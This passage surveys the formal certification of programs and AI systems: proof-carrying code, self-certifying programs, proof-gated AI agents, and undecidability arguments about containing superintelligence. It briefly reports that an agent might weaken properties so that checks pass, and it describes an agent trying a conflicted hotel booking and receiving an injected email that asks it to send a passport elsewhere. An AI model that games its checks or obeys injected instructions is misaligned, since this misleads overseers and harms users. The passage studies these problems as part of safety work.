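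Better procedures have closed this gap on the benchmark. In *Specula*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026) built an agent that repeatedly compares its model with the running code and revises it. The agent now gets full marks for conformance and for the required properties. They warn that an agent told only to match the recorded behaviour may weaken the properties or distort the model until everything passes. Specula therefore checks both that the model allows everything the code was seen to do and that it excludes states that break the required properties. The agent has found 249 bugs in 48 open-source systems and reproduced each one in the actual code.

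Specula gets many of the properties it checks from the software itself and its documentation. In a standard Raft system, an entry counts as committed only once most servers have saved it to permanent storage. Specula's agent saw that MongoDB can be configured to count an entry as committed while it is only in memory, concluded from the project's revision history that this was deliberate, and wrote a weaker property to match. This is sensible when looking for bugs, where the standard is what the developers intended. A public certifier could not work this way, because a rule inferred from a company's program and documents would tend to permit whatever the company had decided to do.

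A regulator would need examples from outside the program, as Agarwal and colleagues had from Codeforces. For the drone rule, aviation lawyers who cannot read the formula could still supply cases and say whether each is legal. Over an empty field, a drone is legal at 119 metres but not at 121. In the EU, a drone may fly at 160 metres beside a 150-metre chimney if the chimney's owner requests it, but the formula would wrongly forbid that flight.

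## Programs that come with a proof

Once a rule such as the drone's height limit exists as a formula, someone still has to prove that a particular program obeys it. This is hard for the machine about to run the program, which may have received it from a stranger, as a binary, with no explanation of why it is safe. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, devised proof-carrying code, which requires the program's author to supply the proof.

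They wanted to let applications install small programs in the kernel, the core of an operating system, where a faulty program can damage anything in memory. Their method has five steps:

1. The recipient publishes a safety policy. It describes formally which operations a program may perform, what the recipient guarantees when the program starts, and which rules of logic a proof may use.
2. The producer compiles the program, proves that the binary obeys the policy, and ships the binary and the proof together.
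3. The recipient's own tool, the formula generator, reads the binary and derives a formula from it. If the formula is true, the binary obeys the policy.
4. A proof checker tests whether the enclosed proof really proves that formula.
5. If it does, the machine runs the binary as often as it likes, with no safety checks along the way.

The third step relies on an imaginary version of the processor that checks every memory access and stops if the policy forbids the access. The real processor makes no such checks, but if someone proves that the imaginary processor never has to stop, the real one will behave in the same way without them.

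In Necula and Lee's first example, the kernel keeps a table with a tag and a data word for each user. Users may install code that reads their own entry, but the code may change the data only if the tag is not zero. A seven-instruction program adds one to the data when this is allowed. The generator works backwards from the last instruction, adding a condition for each memory access and each branch. The resulting formula requires both words to be readable and, if the tag is not zero, the data word to be writable. The kernel's policy guarantees all of this, so the proof is short, and the checker accepted it in 1.4 milliseconds.

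### The drone controller

Suppose a manufacturer supplies a drone controller that commands a climb only if the measured height is at most 116 metres. Its binary is a short loop that reads the altimeter, compares the reading with 116, sends "climb" or "hold" to the motors and waits for the next cycle. The safety policy contains the earlier model of the drone, with its 3-metre sensor error and rise of at most half a metre in a climbing cycle. The policy must also state which memory address operates the motors.

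The loop may run for as long as the battery lasts, so nobody can prove it safe by following it to the end. The producer instead supplies an invariant, a statement that is true when the loop starts and that every pass through the loop preserves. Here the invariant is h ≤ 119.5, where h is the true height. There are three cases:

- **At the start,** h = 0, which is below 119.5.
- **If the controller commands a climb,** the reading m is at most 116. The true height is then at most 116 + 3 = 119 when the cycle begins, and at most 116 + 3 + 0.5 = 119.5 at any moment during it.
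- **If it does not,** h does not rise, so it stays at or below 119.5.

The drone therefore never goes above 119.5 metres. For the loop, the generator produces this formula:

∀h, m ((h ≤ 119.5 ∧ |m − h| ≤ 3) → ((m ≤ 116 → h + 0.5 ≤ 119.5) ∧ (m > 116 → h ≤ 119.5)))

It adds two smaller claims: 0 ≤ 119.5 for the start, and 119.5 ≤ 120 for the rule itself.

The checker receives only these formulas and the proof, with no access to the source code, the altimeter or the drone. The number 116 comes from the binary, 3 and 0.5 from the policy, 119.5 from the producer's invariant, and 120 from the public rule. When the checker accepts the proof, it confirms arithmetic that connects these numbers.

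A full proof would also have to cover every other instruction that writes to memory, because a stray write to the motors' address could start a climb without any comparison. A program might even overwrite its own instructions. In *A Semantic Model of Types and Machine Instructions for Proof-Carrying Code*, Appel and Felty (2000) proved that a program with just two instructions, a load and a jump, was safe. Their invariant had to include the fact that both instructions were still in memory.

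### Why the producer has the harder job

Checking the drone proof takes a few lines of arithmetic once somebody has thought of the invariant, but finding the invariant can be hard, even for a program this small. Suppose each decision to climb lasts for two cycles instead of one. The drone then peaks at 116 + 3 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 120 metres, which is still legal. The obvious invariant, h ≤ 120, no longer works, because a drone at exactly 120 metres with one climbing cycle left would go up to 120.5. No drone can get into that state, but the invariant doesn't exclude it, so the proof fails. The producer has to strengthen the invariant by adding that h ≤ 119.5 whenever a climbing cycle is left. Neither the rule nor the program contains that condition, so a person or a search program has to come up with it.

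Large programs have thousands of loops, and their invariants may describe complicated structures in memory. The checker does not have to find these invariants, since the producer ships them with the code. The recipient does not have to trust them, because a wrong invariant leads to a formula that has no proof.

Necula and Lee's theorem prover, which they called a toy, could not find invariants, so they wrote them by hand for a 39-instruction routine that computes a checksum (a number used to detect transmission errors). The file was 1,610 bytes, the checker took 3.6 milliseconds, and the routine ran twice as fast as the operating system's standard version.

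Checking is fast only if proofs are reasonably short. In the worst case, a proof grows exponentially with the size of the program, particularly where many conditional branches follow one another. Extra invariants help by dividing the program into pieces that can be proved separately. A producer who cannot complete a proof can also insert a run-time check, such as a test that an address is in range before the program writes to it. The check slows the program slightly but makes the proof much easier.

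### What happens if someone tampers with the file

If an attacker changes the controller's limit from 116 to 117, the recipient's generator reads 117 from the binary, and the formula then requires 117 + 3 + 0.5 to be at most 119.5. This is false, so no proof of it exists. The attacker could raise the invariant's bound to 120.5, but would then have to prove that 120.5 ≤ 120, which is also false.

If the attacker lowers the limit to 115, the formula is true. The old proof may no longer fit it, and the machine would then reject a safe program. The attacker can write a new proof and get the altered controller accepted, but that controller still obeys the height limit. Changing only the proof either makes it invalid or gives another valid proof about the same program. So the recipient doesn't need to know who produced the file or who handled it on the way.

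The proof guarantees only that the program meets the policy. An attacker could substitute a controller that never takes off, along with a valid proof that it stays below 120 metres. An owner who wants to be sure the program came from the manufacturer still needs a digital signature.

### The packet-filter experiment

Necula and Lee tested their method on packet filters, small programs that inspect each packet of data arriving from a network and decide whether to pass it to an application. Filters run inside the kernel on every packet, so even a small safety check adds processing time to each one.

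Their policy let a filter read only the packet and 16 bytes of scratch memory, and write only to the scratch memory. All branches had to go forward, which ruled out loops and guaranteed that the filter would finish. They wrote four filters by hand in the assembly language of the DEC Alpha, a fast processor of the time.

| Packets the filter accepts | Instructions | File size, with proof | Time to check the proof |
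|---|---|---|---|
| All internet (IP) packets | 8 | 385 bytes | 0.8 ms |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 bytes | 1.1 ms |
| IP or address-lookup packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 bytes | 2.4 ms |
| Packets for one TCP port | 28 | 814 bytes | 1.7 ms |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code. The prover took 5 to 10 seconds to produce one without help. Sometimes it could not finish until the programmer added a fact about arithmetic, such as that a number greater than zero is also at least zero.

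Necula and Lee then ran the filters on 200,000 packets recorded from a busy network at Carnegie Mellon University and compared them with three other ways of making filters safe. The usual way, an interpreter that checks each instruction as it carries it out, was about ten times slower. The certified filters also ran about 25 per cent faster than filters with checks inserted around memory accesses in the binary. Filters written in Modula-3, a safe programming language whose compiler adds checks where it cannot rule out an error, were slower too. One reason is that the proofs could use the fact that every packet on this kind of network has at least 64 bytes, but the programmers had no way to tell the compiler this.

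Checking the proof takes time at the start, so the certified version of the fourth filter took less total time than the interpreter only after 1,200 packets, and less than the version with inserted checks only after 28,000. At the network's rate of about 1,000 packets a second, that is roughly one second and half a minute, respectively.

This is convincing evidence about speed but weak evidence about scale, because the longest filter had 47 instructions and none had a loop. The proofs also covered only memory access and termination, so a filter that picked out the wrong packets would still have passed.

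### What the recipient still has to trust

Because the proof is about the binary, the recipient does not have to trust the compiler. If the compiler makes a mistake that breaks the policy, the formula derived from the binary will be false. The formula generator, on the other hand, is part of the trusted base, and in practice it was most of it. Wu, Appel and Stump (2003), in *Foundational Proof Checkers with Small Witnesses*, counted the code that users of a later system by Necula had to trust:

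| Component | Lines |
|---|---|
| Formula generator | 23,000 |
| Proof checker | 1,400 |
| Interpreter that helps to keep proofs short | 800 |
| Axioms about data types | 700 |

A formula generator has to interpret every kind of machine instruction correctly. If it leaves out the condition for one kind of write, for example, the producer will prove the wrong formula and the checker will correctly accept the proof, so the program could then write to any memory address.

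The axioms are much shorter, but one of them was wrong, and the fault went unnoticed for more than three years. The system, Special J, compiled programs written in Java, where each object carries a table of the procedures that work on it. Slides by Christopher League show that the faulty axiom let a program take a procedure from one object's table and apply it to a different object. In his example, the procedure reads the address of a list from the first object and writes the number 42 into that list. The second object holds an ordinary integer in the same place, so the program uses the integer as an address and writes there. Whoever chooses the integer can therefore choose which part of memory the program overwrites.

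Appel (2001), in *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, proposed removing both the generator and the axioms about types. The recipient writes down in logic what each machine instruction does to the registers and memory. An instruction that would break the policy has no next state, and a program is safe if it can never reach a state with no next state. For a program p, which is a list of numbers, the theorem to prove is safe(p), and no tool has to generate that statement. The producer must prove everything else from the axioms of logic and arithmetic, including any rules about data types. The producer could not have proved League's faulty rule, because it was false.

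*A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (Appel, Michael and colleagues, 2003) presents a checker of this kind for the Sparc processor. An auditor has to trust 803 lines of C and another 1,865 lines of axioms and definitions, so most of the reading is the statement of the theorem. More than half of the trusted lines describe the processor. The paper cites an estimate that early web browsers with Java had about one security bug per 3,000 lines. At that rate, a trusted base of 26,000 lines would contain about nine such bugs, and this one would contain about one. The C code compiles to 3,900 machine instructions, few enough for a determined person to read in full to check that the compiler has not added a back door.

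The smaller trusted base requires much more work from producers. Appel's group had written about 30,000 lines of machine-checked proof by 2001, and was stuck for over a year on how to handle data that a program can change after creating it. By 2003 the supporting definitions and proofs came to about 100,000 lines. The proofs for individual programs were also up to about 1,000 times the size of the program. Necula's proofs had been about four times the size of the program, and in a later format about an eighth, although this excludes type information that Special J took from a separate file.

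Wu and colleagues solved the size problem by splitting the proof in two. The producer first sends a set of general rules about typed programs, with a proof of each rule, and the checker verifies these once. After that, each program needs only a short hint that shows how to apply the rules. The method added 366 lines to the trusted base.

Another option is to prove the checker correct. Tan describes proof checkers built with CakeML, a system in which programmers verify and compile software entirely inside a theorem prover, so the guarantee covers the final machine code. Users must then trust the theorem prover instead. Appel and colleagues argued that any such proof for their own checker would depend on a larger trusted base than the checker's.

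### Programs that certify each answer

Often we only need to know that a program's latest answer is right, not that all its answers will be. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, by Namjoshi and Zuck, describes programs that produce evidence for each answer as they run. A small validator checks the evidence. Only the validator needs a formal proof, however large or untidy the main program is.

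A sorting program can return, along with the sorted numbers, a list of their positions in the input. Given 7, 3, 5, it returns 3, 5, 7 and the list 2, 3, 1. The validator checks that the output is in order, that each number matches the input at the listed position, and that no position occurs twice. Without the last check, a program could return 3, 3, 3 with the list 2, 2, 2. These checks take time proportional to the length of the input, whereas checking the output without the positions is about as hard as sorting. One verified validator works for every sorting program that returns such a list.

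Producing evidence on each run can take much less work than proving a compiler correct for every program. Namjoshi and Zuck compare two projects on the same compiler step, which is about 1,000 lines of code. Proving that the step always preserves a program's behaviour took about 10,000 lines of proof and more than a year of an expert's time. Making the step produce evidence on each run took 200 extra lines and three weeks. The evidence is a table that matches the program's states before and after the step, and the validator tests whether the two versions stay matched as they run.

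This approach is easiest when the rule concerns a single answer and the evidence for that answer is short. For example, a route that visits every town on a map exactly once proves that such a route exists. But when no such route exists, nobody knows a way to prove it that is always short. Namjoshi and Zuck also leave open how to certify programs that never finish, such as operating systems, and machine-learning models whose task has no precise specification.

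The user also needs a fallback, because a failed check leaves them without an answer. A compiler can return to the version of the program before the failed step. For the drone, engineers could put a small verified gate between the controller and the motors. The gate would pass on a command to climb only if the altimeter reads 116 metres or less, and would otherwise order the motors to hold. The earlier proof then applies to the gate, so the controller could be anything, even a neural network. This works because holding is always safe in the simple model of the drone. Holding is not always safe in an updraft, so the gate would then need a proven way to bring the drone down.

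### Proofs between AI agents

In the 1990s, writing proofs was too much work for most producers. AI systems now write many of them, and several researchers have returned to proof-carrying code for AI agents that deal with strangers. The essay *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix*, by a former doctoral student of Necula's, describes hypothetical agents that sell each other new skills as code. A signature on the code would not be enough to protect the buyer, because harmful code can come from a legitimate source. This happened when a new maintainer of a popular JavaScript package added code that attacked certain bitcoin users. With proof-carrying code, a buyer could check a skill without trusting the seller.

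The essay distinguishes three properties a buyer might ask for. Functional correctness means the code computes exactly the right result, and it usually takes the most work to prove. Isolation means the code does not interfere with the rest of the system, and safe programming languages already enforce much of this automatically. Side-channel security means the code does not leak secrets through signals such as its running time.

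Other proposals attach proofs to an agent's actions. Meijer (2026), in *I've never seen anything scarier than an LLM with tool calls*, wants agents to submit a plan with a safety proof before carrying out any of it. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, instead require a proof for each action, so the agent can change its plans as it learns more. Their agent works inside a program, the Airlock, that controls all its access to the outside world. Before each action, the Airlock derives the statement to be proved from the contract, descriptions of the agent's tools and what the agent has seen so far. The agent supplies a proof in Lean, and the Airlock carries out the action only if the proof is valid.

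In one example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights in hotels and obtain a visa. The contract limits spending to 2,000 euros, allows only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and allows the passport to be sent only to the consulate. The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating yet, so the required statement is false and the Airlock blocks the booking. Later, the agent receives an email with instructions to send the passport to another address, and the Airlock blocks this too because the required statement is again false. The Airlock can block both actions without detecting the conflict of interest or recognising the email as an attack. When the agent proves that the bookings and the visa are in place, the Airlock releases the agent's fee of 300 euros.

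Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's conditions hold at every moment whatever the agent does, as long as the proof checker, the Airlock's software and the tool descriptions are correct. If the booking tool's description left out a fee, the agent could prove that it was within the budget and still overspend. The hotel ratings are a weaker point because no formula defines a good hotel. Instead, the two sides agree in advance on a language model and a prompt, and the contract treats that model's rating as the truth. A hotel with enough fake reviews could get an 8, and the agent would then have a valid proof that it may book a room there.

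## What undecidability rules out and what it leaves possible

Proof-carrying code requires the supplier of a program to do the hard work of proving that it obeys a rule. Logicians proved in the twentieth century that the more convenient alternative, an algorithm that correctly decides whether any given program obeys any given rule, cannot exist. Several researchers have gone further and argued that, for the same reason, nobody can certify advanced AI.

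### The halting problem

A program halts on an input if it eventually stops. The halting problem is to find one algorithm that correctly decides, for every program and input, whether the program halts on that input. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved in 1936 that no such algorithm exists. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) gives a short version of the proof.

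Suppose such an algorithm, H, exists. Programs are text, so a program can read another program, as a compiler does, or even itself.

1. Write a program G that reads the text of any program p and asks H whether p halts when its input is its own text.
2. If H answers yes, G goes into an endless loop. If H answers no, G stops.
3. Run G on its own text. If H answers that G halts, G loops forever. If H answers that G does not halt, G stops.

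H is wrong about G in both cases. Anyone who had H could write G in a few lines, so H cannot exist.

In principle, one can confirm that a program halts by running it until it stops. But a program that is still running may stop in the next minute or never, and no algorithm can compute in general how long to wait. If an algorithm could compute the longest possible run of any halting program of a given length, it could run each program of that length for that long and conclude that any program still running would never stop. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard*, an essay based on a conference talk, cites a bound showing that, on a very simple kind of computer, a program with only six states can run for more than 7.4 × 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps before halting.

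### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice extended the halting result to almost every question about what a program computes. A semantic property is a property of what a program computes, not how its text is written. It is trivial if every program has it or none does. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given non-trivial semantic property.

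Suppose a rule forbids programs from sending anything to an unlisted address. No checker can decide for every program whether it ever breaks this rule. If one could, it would also solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. To find out whether a program p halts on an input x, someone could write a new program, Q, that runs p on x without network access and then sends one byte to an unlisted address. Q breaks the rule if and only if p halts on x, so the checker could determine whether p halts from Q's text, without anyone running Q.

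The same construction works for any other non-trivial semantic property. Suppose a program that loops forever without output lacks the property, and let q be a program that has it. Let Q run p on x, discard the result and then behave like q. Q then has the property exactly when p halts on x. If the looping program has the property instead, let q be a program that lacks it, and a "yes" from the checker then means that p does not halt on x.

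So every checking algorithm gives a wrong answer, or no answer, for some programs. People can still prove that a particular program is safe, as with the drone controller. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, stresses that Rice's theorem concerns deciding a property for every program, not for any one of them. For a single program, either an algorithm that always answers yes or one that always answers no is correct, but we still have to find out which.

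*Turing kicked us out of Heaven* (Computer Things, 2023) lists famous mathematical questions that an algorithm for the halting problem would answer, including the Riemann hypothesis. A program can search for a counterexample to the hypothesis and halt if it finds one. The hypothesis is true if and only if this program never halts, which the algorithm would determine from the program's text.

### Computers with finite memory

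Turing's proof assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A program with a fixed amount of memory and no further input must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, after which it repeats forever. An algorithm can therefore decide whether the program halts by running it and recording each state until it stops or a state repeats.

The number of states makes this useless in practice. A memory of 64 bytes, about enough for one line of text, has 2⁵¹² possible states. That is about 10¹⁵⁴, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

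*Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* adds a time limit to Turing's proof to show that there is no general shortcut either. Suppose an algorithm could always tell, in fewer than n steps, whether a program halts within n steps. A program like G could run the algorithm on itself and do the opposite, stopping at once if the answer was no and looping for n steps if it was yes. The algorithm would then be wrong about that program. Roughly speaking, no method can predict what every program will do in n steps much faster than by running it.

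Checking finite programs is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains every yes-or-no question that a computer can answer with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes, and a PSPACE-complete question is as hard as any of them. All known methods need exponential time in the worst case. The problem is this hard even for programs without loops. The essay gives an example made of seven one-line functions that only call one another with the values true and false. Six variables have 64 possible combinations, but each extra variable doubles the number, and 300 variables have about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

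These results describe the worst case. A proof does not have to check every state individually. The drone's true height could take infinitely many values, yet its proof had three cases. The number of states is therefore a poor guide to how hard a particular program is to verify. A large program may be easy to verify if it has a simple invariant, and a ten-line program may be too hard for anyone to verify.

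### What each way round costs

Some programming languages allow only loops that count down to zero, so every program written in them halts. Some halting programs cannot be written in these languages, and a server that should run until someone switches it off needs special treatment.

Even a program that is guaranteed to halt can be hard to verify. The essay's ten-line example takes an even number, looks for two primes that add up to it and crashes if there are none. Every loop counts down, so the program always halts, and the part that tests for primes is correct. But if integers can be as large as necessary, proving that the program never crashes would mean proving Goldbach's conjecture, which had gone unproven for 270 years when the essay appeared.

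Englert and colleagues prove a more general result. For any program p and input x, one can write a program A that takes a string of any length n as input. A simulates the first n steps of p on x and executes a forbidden instruction only if p halts within those steps. A always finishes quickly, in time proportional to n, but some string triggers the forbidden instruction if and only if p halts on x. So no algorithm can decide, for every fast program, whether it can ever execute a forbidden instruction.

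Stricter languages help more, but programmers can do less with them. Necula and Lee's packet filters could not jump backwards, and a language with no network instruction makes the rule about unlisted addresses easy to enforce.

A **sound check** never accepts a program that breaks the rule. By Rice's theorem, a sound check that always gives an answer must reject some programs that obey the rule. It must reject infinitely many of them, since otherwise its designers could add a list of the exceptions and have a perfect check.

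For the data centre, a simple sound check would accept a program only if every instruction that sends data comes directly after a test that blocks any address not on the approved list. This rejects many programs that obey the rule but lack the test. Developers can add the test to these programs, which then behave exactly as before, only slightly more slowly. The check therefore rules out some program texts but no useful behaviour. This works only for rules that a machine can test at the moment of action, which excludes rules such as "give sound medical advice".

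A certifier can require a program's producer to supply a proof that the program is safe. A proof checker reads a finite proof one step at a time, so it always finishes, whatever the program might do. However, some safe programs have no proof, and others have only very long ones. The certifier also cannot calculate how long a proof to allow. If a formula gave the greatest length that a proof of halting could need, an algorithm could search all proofs up to that length and solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The certifier therefore has to choose a limit that will exclude some safe programs.

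Tegmark and Omohundro expect proofs of manageable length for most useful software. They observe that good programmers always have an argument for why their code is correct, and that they divide large programs into parts that a prover can handle separately. If a proof of length 2n splits into two halves, the search shrinks from about 2²ⁿ possibilities to 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ. The Goldbach program is a counterexample because it divides neatly into parts, but all the difficulty lies in combining them. The essay also cites a 2005 result that dividing a program into modules probably does not make verification tractable in general. Still, Tegmark and Omohundro's expectation is reasonable for programs that people write with a proof in mind. It is less reasonable for a trained neural network, since nobody had an argument for why its weights were correct when training produced them.

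A machine can stop any program after a fixed time. Computer Things describes a conference speaker who claimed that a programming language had solved the halting problem because all its programs had a timeout. With a timeout, a program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture would always halt, but it would test the conjecture only up to some number, so its halting would no longer mean that the conjecture is false.

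A machine can also check each action before carrying it out, as the gate between the drone's controller and its motors does. *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (Jilk, 2016) calls such a device a "deontological governor". It reads what an agent has perceived and done so far, and passes on the agent's next action only if the governor's rule permits it. Engineers can verify the governor once, because it stays the same when the agent learns or developers rewrite the agent's code. A program must be able to evaluate the rule, and the rule must permit at least one action in every situation. A change to the agent's sensors or motors requires a new version of the rule. The rule must also forbid the agent from tampering with the governor, and tampering may be difficult to define.

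### Lethal robots and superintelligence

Englert and colleagues apply the halting problem to machines that make moral decisions. In their thought experiment, an engineer with a criminal past has written the software for a railway switch and hands over the source code. A robot must release her if the software can never send a train onto a track where people are working, and keep her in custody otherwise. The robot has all the facts that determine the right choice, but no program can choose correctly for every possible piece of switch software. Englert and colleagues conclude that any computer-controlled weapon will fail to identify the right action in at least some cases.

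The puzzle depends on both mistakes being unacceptable. A certifier of switch software has an easier task because it can refuse to install the switch and let the engineer go home. If the refusal is wrong, the railway goes without a good switch, but nobody loses their freedom. Englert and colleagues recommend something similar, which is that the producer of an intelligent machine should have to supply a specification, the software and a computer-checkable proof. In a report on their paper, Motherboard also pointed out that the halting problem does not prevent people from proving that programs do the right thing.

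Englert and colleagues' military example is harder to dismiss, because both refusing to act and acting wrongly can kill people. A drone lands on a convoy of self-driving cars, inspects the control software, and must use deadly force if and only if the software is malicious. A certifier can avoid the limit set by the theorem only when it is safe to reject a program. Englert and colleagues concede that the undecidable cases may be rare and artificial. They also worry that governments will cite the theorem to excuse unlawful killings as "provably" unavoidable.

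A similar argument about superintelligence has had more attention. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, a preprint of a paper published in 2021, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) define containment as stopping a machine when its program would harm people and letting it act otherwise. Their proof uses a program that runs an arbitrary computation and then executes a command to harm people. Deciding whether this program does harm means deciding whether the computation halts, as with the byte sent to an unlisted address. They assume that a superintelligent machine can simulate any program, so the same result applies to it.

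The paper's definition requires the controller to allow every harmless run, but a certifier has no such duty. The proof also assumes that the arbitrary computation harms nobody while it runs, because it is isolated from the outside world. In the paper's own model, then, a gate that blocks the harmful command would contain every program, however intelligent. The serious problem that remains is one of specification, not computability, because nobody can list all the commands that would harm people.

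Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate the objection that verification works for restricted programs. They answer that a superintelligence would need a language that can express any program, and the state of the world as its input. But people can still prove things about particular programs written in a general-purpose language, and they have verified an entire operating system kernel written in C. The point about the world as input is stronger, but it concerns the size of the task, which their theorem does not address.

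They also compare the task with the "busy beaver" problem, which is to find the most symbols a tiny program can write before it halts. This problem is undecidable in general. When they wrote, every attempt to show that about 40 programs with only five states never halt had failed, and they argued that a superintelligence must be harder to analyse. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled every five-state program with a proof checked by computer. This is good evidence that a problem can be undecidable in general and still be solved for particular cases. But the record-holding program was found in 1989, and it took 35 years to prove that no other five-state program could beat it.

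Alfonseca and colleagues also infer from Rice's theorem that people might not be able to tell when a superintelligent machine has arrived. Fox rejects this inference because the theorem covers only properties determined by a program's inputs and outputs, and intelligence plausibly also depends on speed. A version of ChatGPT that took a year over each reply would seem much less intelligent, even if every reply were the same. Fox is right that the theorem does not apply directly to such a property, so the proof fails. But the property could still be undecidable, and Fox gives an example of a property outside Rice's theorem that is. This makes little difference to a certifier, which can ask for a proof about the specific program it is certifying whether or not the property is decidable.

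### AI that halts by construction

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that no algorithm can tell for every AI system whether it is aligned, meaning that its outputs always satisfy a given test. They propose that developers start from a few components proved to have the desired property and combine them only by operations that preserve it. This would give infinitely many AI systems with a guarantee, though many other systems would have none. No undecidability theorem prevents a certifier from accepting the guaranteed systems and refusing the rest.

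They would also require every system to halt. An ordinary neural network always halts because it performs a fixed number of additions and multiplications for each input. If the input has L bits, a checker can try all 2ᴸ inputs and test every output. A prompt of 1,000 characters, at 8 bits each, has about 10²⁴⁰⁸ possible values, so this is possible only in principle. As a practical alternative, they propose a filter, in which a program called the judge tests each output as it appears and replaces any that fails with a harmless standard reply. The filtered system then always passes the judge's test, and no one has to prove anything about the network.

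Undecidability returns when a system contains loops, as when a chatbot produces text piece by piece until its output signals the end, or an agent calls the chatbot again and again. Melo and colleagues propose adding a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a limited number of steps. They suggest limiting an exhaustive check to around 2⁸⁰ steps and the system to about 32 final states, so that experts can examine each one.

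Melo and colleagues claim that guaranteed halting makes alignment decidable. This is true if inputs have a maximum length. Without a maximum, the fast program A is a counterexample, because it always halts but no general algorithm can tell whether such programs ever misbehave. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that halting does not make a system aligned, and that the main practical difficulty is defining the judge. A judge that looks at one output at a time could approve a series of steps that each look harmless but together cause harm.

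### Self-modification and chains of supervisors

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) presents the broadest case against certification. Gumbau Mezquita tries to rebut the remaining objections, including the objection that undecidability doesn't matter because real computers are finite. In 1950 the mathematician Boris Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita infers that no algorithm can decide whether a safety property holds across all possible finite computers, although the question is decidable for any fixed one.

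A certifier rarely needs to answer that question. It needs a proof about one program on one model of a machine, or on a family of machines covered by a general argument the producer has found. Trakhtenbrot's theorem allows many such arguments. The drone proof, for instance, makes no assumption about the size of the controller's memory.

A second argument concerns AI that rewrites itself. Suppose a procedure turns each version of a system into the next, and versions that behave alike have successors that behave alike. Then whether a modification preserves safety, meaning that the next version is safe if and only if the current one is, depends only on what the current version computes. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can predict this for every version. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a lasting certificate is possible only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes.

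This conclusion is too strong, because a certifier who requires a new certificate for each version does not have to predict how the system will change. The system writes out its next version, somebody supplies a proof that this text is safe, and the machine keeps the old version unless the proof is valid. If the first version is safe, every later version is safe too, however much the system changes. The theorem does not apply to this procedure because it assumes one that turns at least one safe version into an unsafe one.

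Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a system could stop for a new check after each change, and that the theorem does not apply if the permitted changes are suitably restricted. Gumbau Mezquita also warns of an "uncertified window" in which a new version acts while its check is still running. This can happen only on a machine that runs programs before their checks finish. A system that waits for each check, however, loses every improvement that nobody can prove safe.

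Verification could take a lot of work for AI that learns continuously. Jilk notes that developers would have to repeat the proof after every modification, and that a proof about a learning system must allow for everything it might experience. If an agent writes a successor to run somewhere else, enforcing a rule that permits only safe successors would require deciding whether arbitrary programs are safe, which is undecidable. Jilk suggests requiring every successor to use the same governor, but such successors need the same kinds of inputs and outputs as the original.

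Finally, Gumbau Mezquita argues that using one AI to supervise another creates an endless chain of supervisors, because a supervisor that can fully assess a general AI must itself be a general AI and so needs its own supervisor. This is a reasonable objection to supervisors that rely on their own judgement, but it does not apply to a proof checker, which can stay a few hundred lines long however complicated the program is.

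Gumbau Mezquita responds to the idea of a simpler supervisor by proving that any verifier that checks a system's behaviour on finitely many inputs can miss a violation on some other input. This is a sound argument against relying on tests. The paper then claims that every verifier that finishes in finite time has the same limitation, which is false for proofs. The drone proof used three short cases to cover every height and altimeter reading that the drone's model allows, including those nobody had tried.

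### When a safety property has no proof

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue from logic, but they conclude that proof is indispensable rather than unattainable. They start from Gödel's completeness theorem of 1929, which establishes that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. A model is a mathematical structure in which the axioms are true. They add that even the largest computers have a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it.

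This is correct for a completely described finite machine, and showing it does not require Gödel's results. Suppose the rule is that the machine must never enter a forbidden state. Either some sequence of inputs leads to such a state, or a complete list of the reachable states proves that none is forbidden.

But for a machine with 64 bytes of memory, the list could have 10¹⁵⁴ entries. Shorter proofs often exist, as for the drone, but probably not always. Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow studied formulas built from true-or-false variables and the words "and", "or" and "not". They showed that if every such formula that is always true has a reasonably short proof, then two classes of problems, NP and coNP, are the same, which most complexity theorists doubt. So a machine may well be safe even though the proof is too long for anyone to write down. The lack of a known proof is then no evidence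 that an attacker can get in. A violation that does exist may be just as hard to find, as with the secret key behind a digital signature.

The inference fails completely for programs with unlimited memory, because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931. One version of the theorem follows from the halting problem. If a set of axioms proves only true statements about programs, and a computer can check its proofs, then an algorithm can generate all the proofs one after another. If every true statement about halting had a proof, this algorithm would eventually find, for each program, a proof that it halts or a proof that it doesn't, which would solve the halting problem. No algorithm can do that, so some program runs forever although the axioms cannot prove that it does.

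The two theorems are compatible because axioms about numbers and programs have unintended models, which contain extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones. In such a model, the program may halt after one of these extra numbers of steps, even though it never halts on a real computer. The statement that it never halts is then false in some model, so the completeness theorem does not guarantee a proof of it.

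Most mathematicians take a set of axioms called ZFC as the foundation of their subject. Logicians have built programs that generate every theorem of ZFC and stop if they find a contradiction. Nearly all mathematicians believe that such a program will run forever, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZFC cannot prove this unless ZFC is contradictory. *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* describes a version that Stefan O'Rear wrote for a very simple computer. The program has 1,919 states, which makes it comparable to 100 or 200 lines of Python.

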